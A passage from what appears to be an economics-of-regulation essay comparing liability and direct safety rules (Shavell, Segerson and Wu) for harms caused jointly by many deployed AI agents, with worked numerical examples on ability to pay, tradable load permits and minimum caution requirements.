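Without the retroactive charge, a threat of future payments gives little incentive to a deployer that plans to leave next month. Segerson and Wu also judge the target on average and leave out chance effects such as weather, but a platform that judged it monthly might impose a permanent tax after one month of bad luck. A threat is most likely to suffice when the same companies will stay for years, the platform averages outages over a long period, and everyone believes the platform will carry out the threat.

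### Rules before the harm or liability after it

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits with direct rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concludes that lawsuits are suited to the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules.

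Ability to pay matters most when a harm is rare and very large. A 1% chance of a $10 million loss has an expected cost of $100,000. But if five deployers have $30,000 each, they can lose only $150,000 between them, so their combined expected payment is $1,500. No rule for dividing liability among them can make them bear the full $100,000 expected cost.

Many joint harms are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, because victims may not know which agents were involved or may each lose too little to sue. If a price-fixing loop costs 100,000 customers $5 each, none will hire a lawyer, but a regulator could have capped or monitored the prices.

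Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation does, because a company knows its own business better than an official does. When many agents cause a harm together, however, each deployer knows what it would cost to slow its own agent down, but only the platform sees the total load and which other agents are present. This suggests that the platform should limit the total load and let the deployers settle who slows down and by how much, as in a tradable permit scheme.

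Penalizing the result costs less to administer, because a regulator has to check everyone all the time, whereas a court acts only after something has gone wrong. For rare, small harms with an identifiable culprit, inspections could easily cost more than they save.

Shavell (1984) argues in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators lack information and defendants may escape paying. Suppose that in the example with unequal costs, one of the three low-cost deployers has no assets and so ignores the ambient tax. The tax alone then saves $5,000. If the platform also requires at least half a unit of caution from everyone, the saving rises to about $5,900. The two high-cost deployers would take half a unit anyway, so the rule costs them nothing. However, the platform must be able to observe whether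 each deployer meets the minimum.

A penalty can work even if it arrives long after the harm, because companies act on what they expect to pay. But it comes too late when money cannot repair the loss, as with a patient in a delayed ambulance, or when the deployer has closed down before it has to pay. If nobody foresaw the interaction, penalties and specific rules both fail, because deployers cannot guard against a danger they haven't imagined and regulators cannot write a rule for it. General limits on speed, volume and the number of copies of one model don't depend on such foresight, and an automatic halt needs only a sign that something is going wrong.
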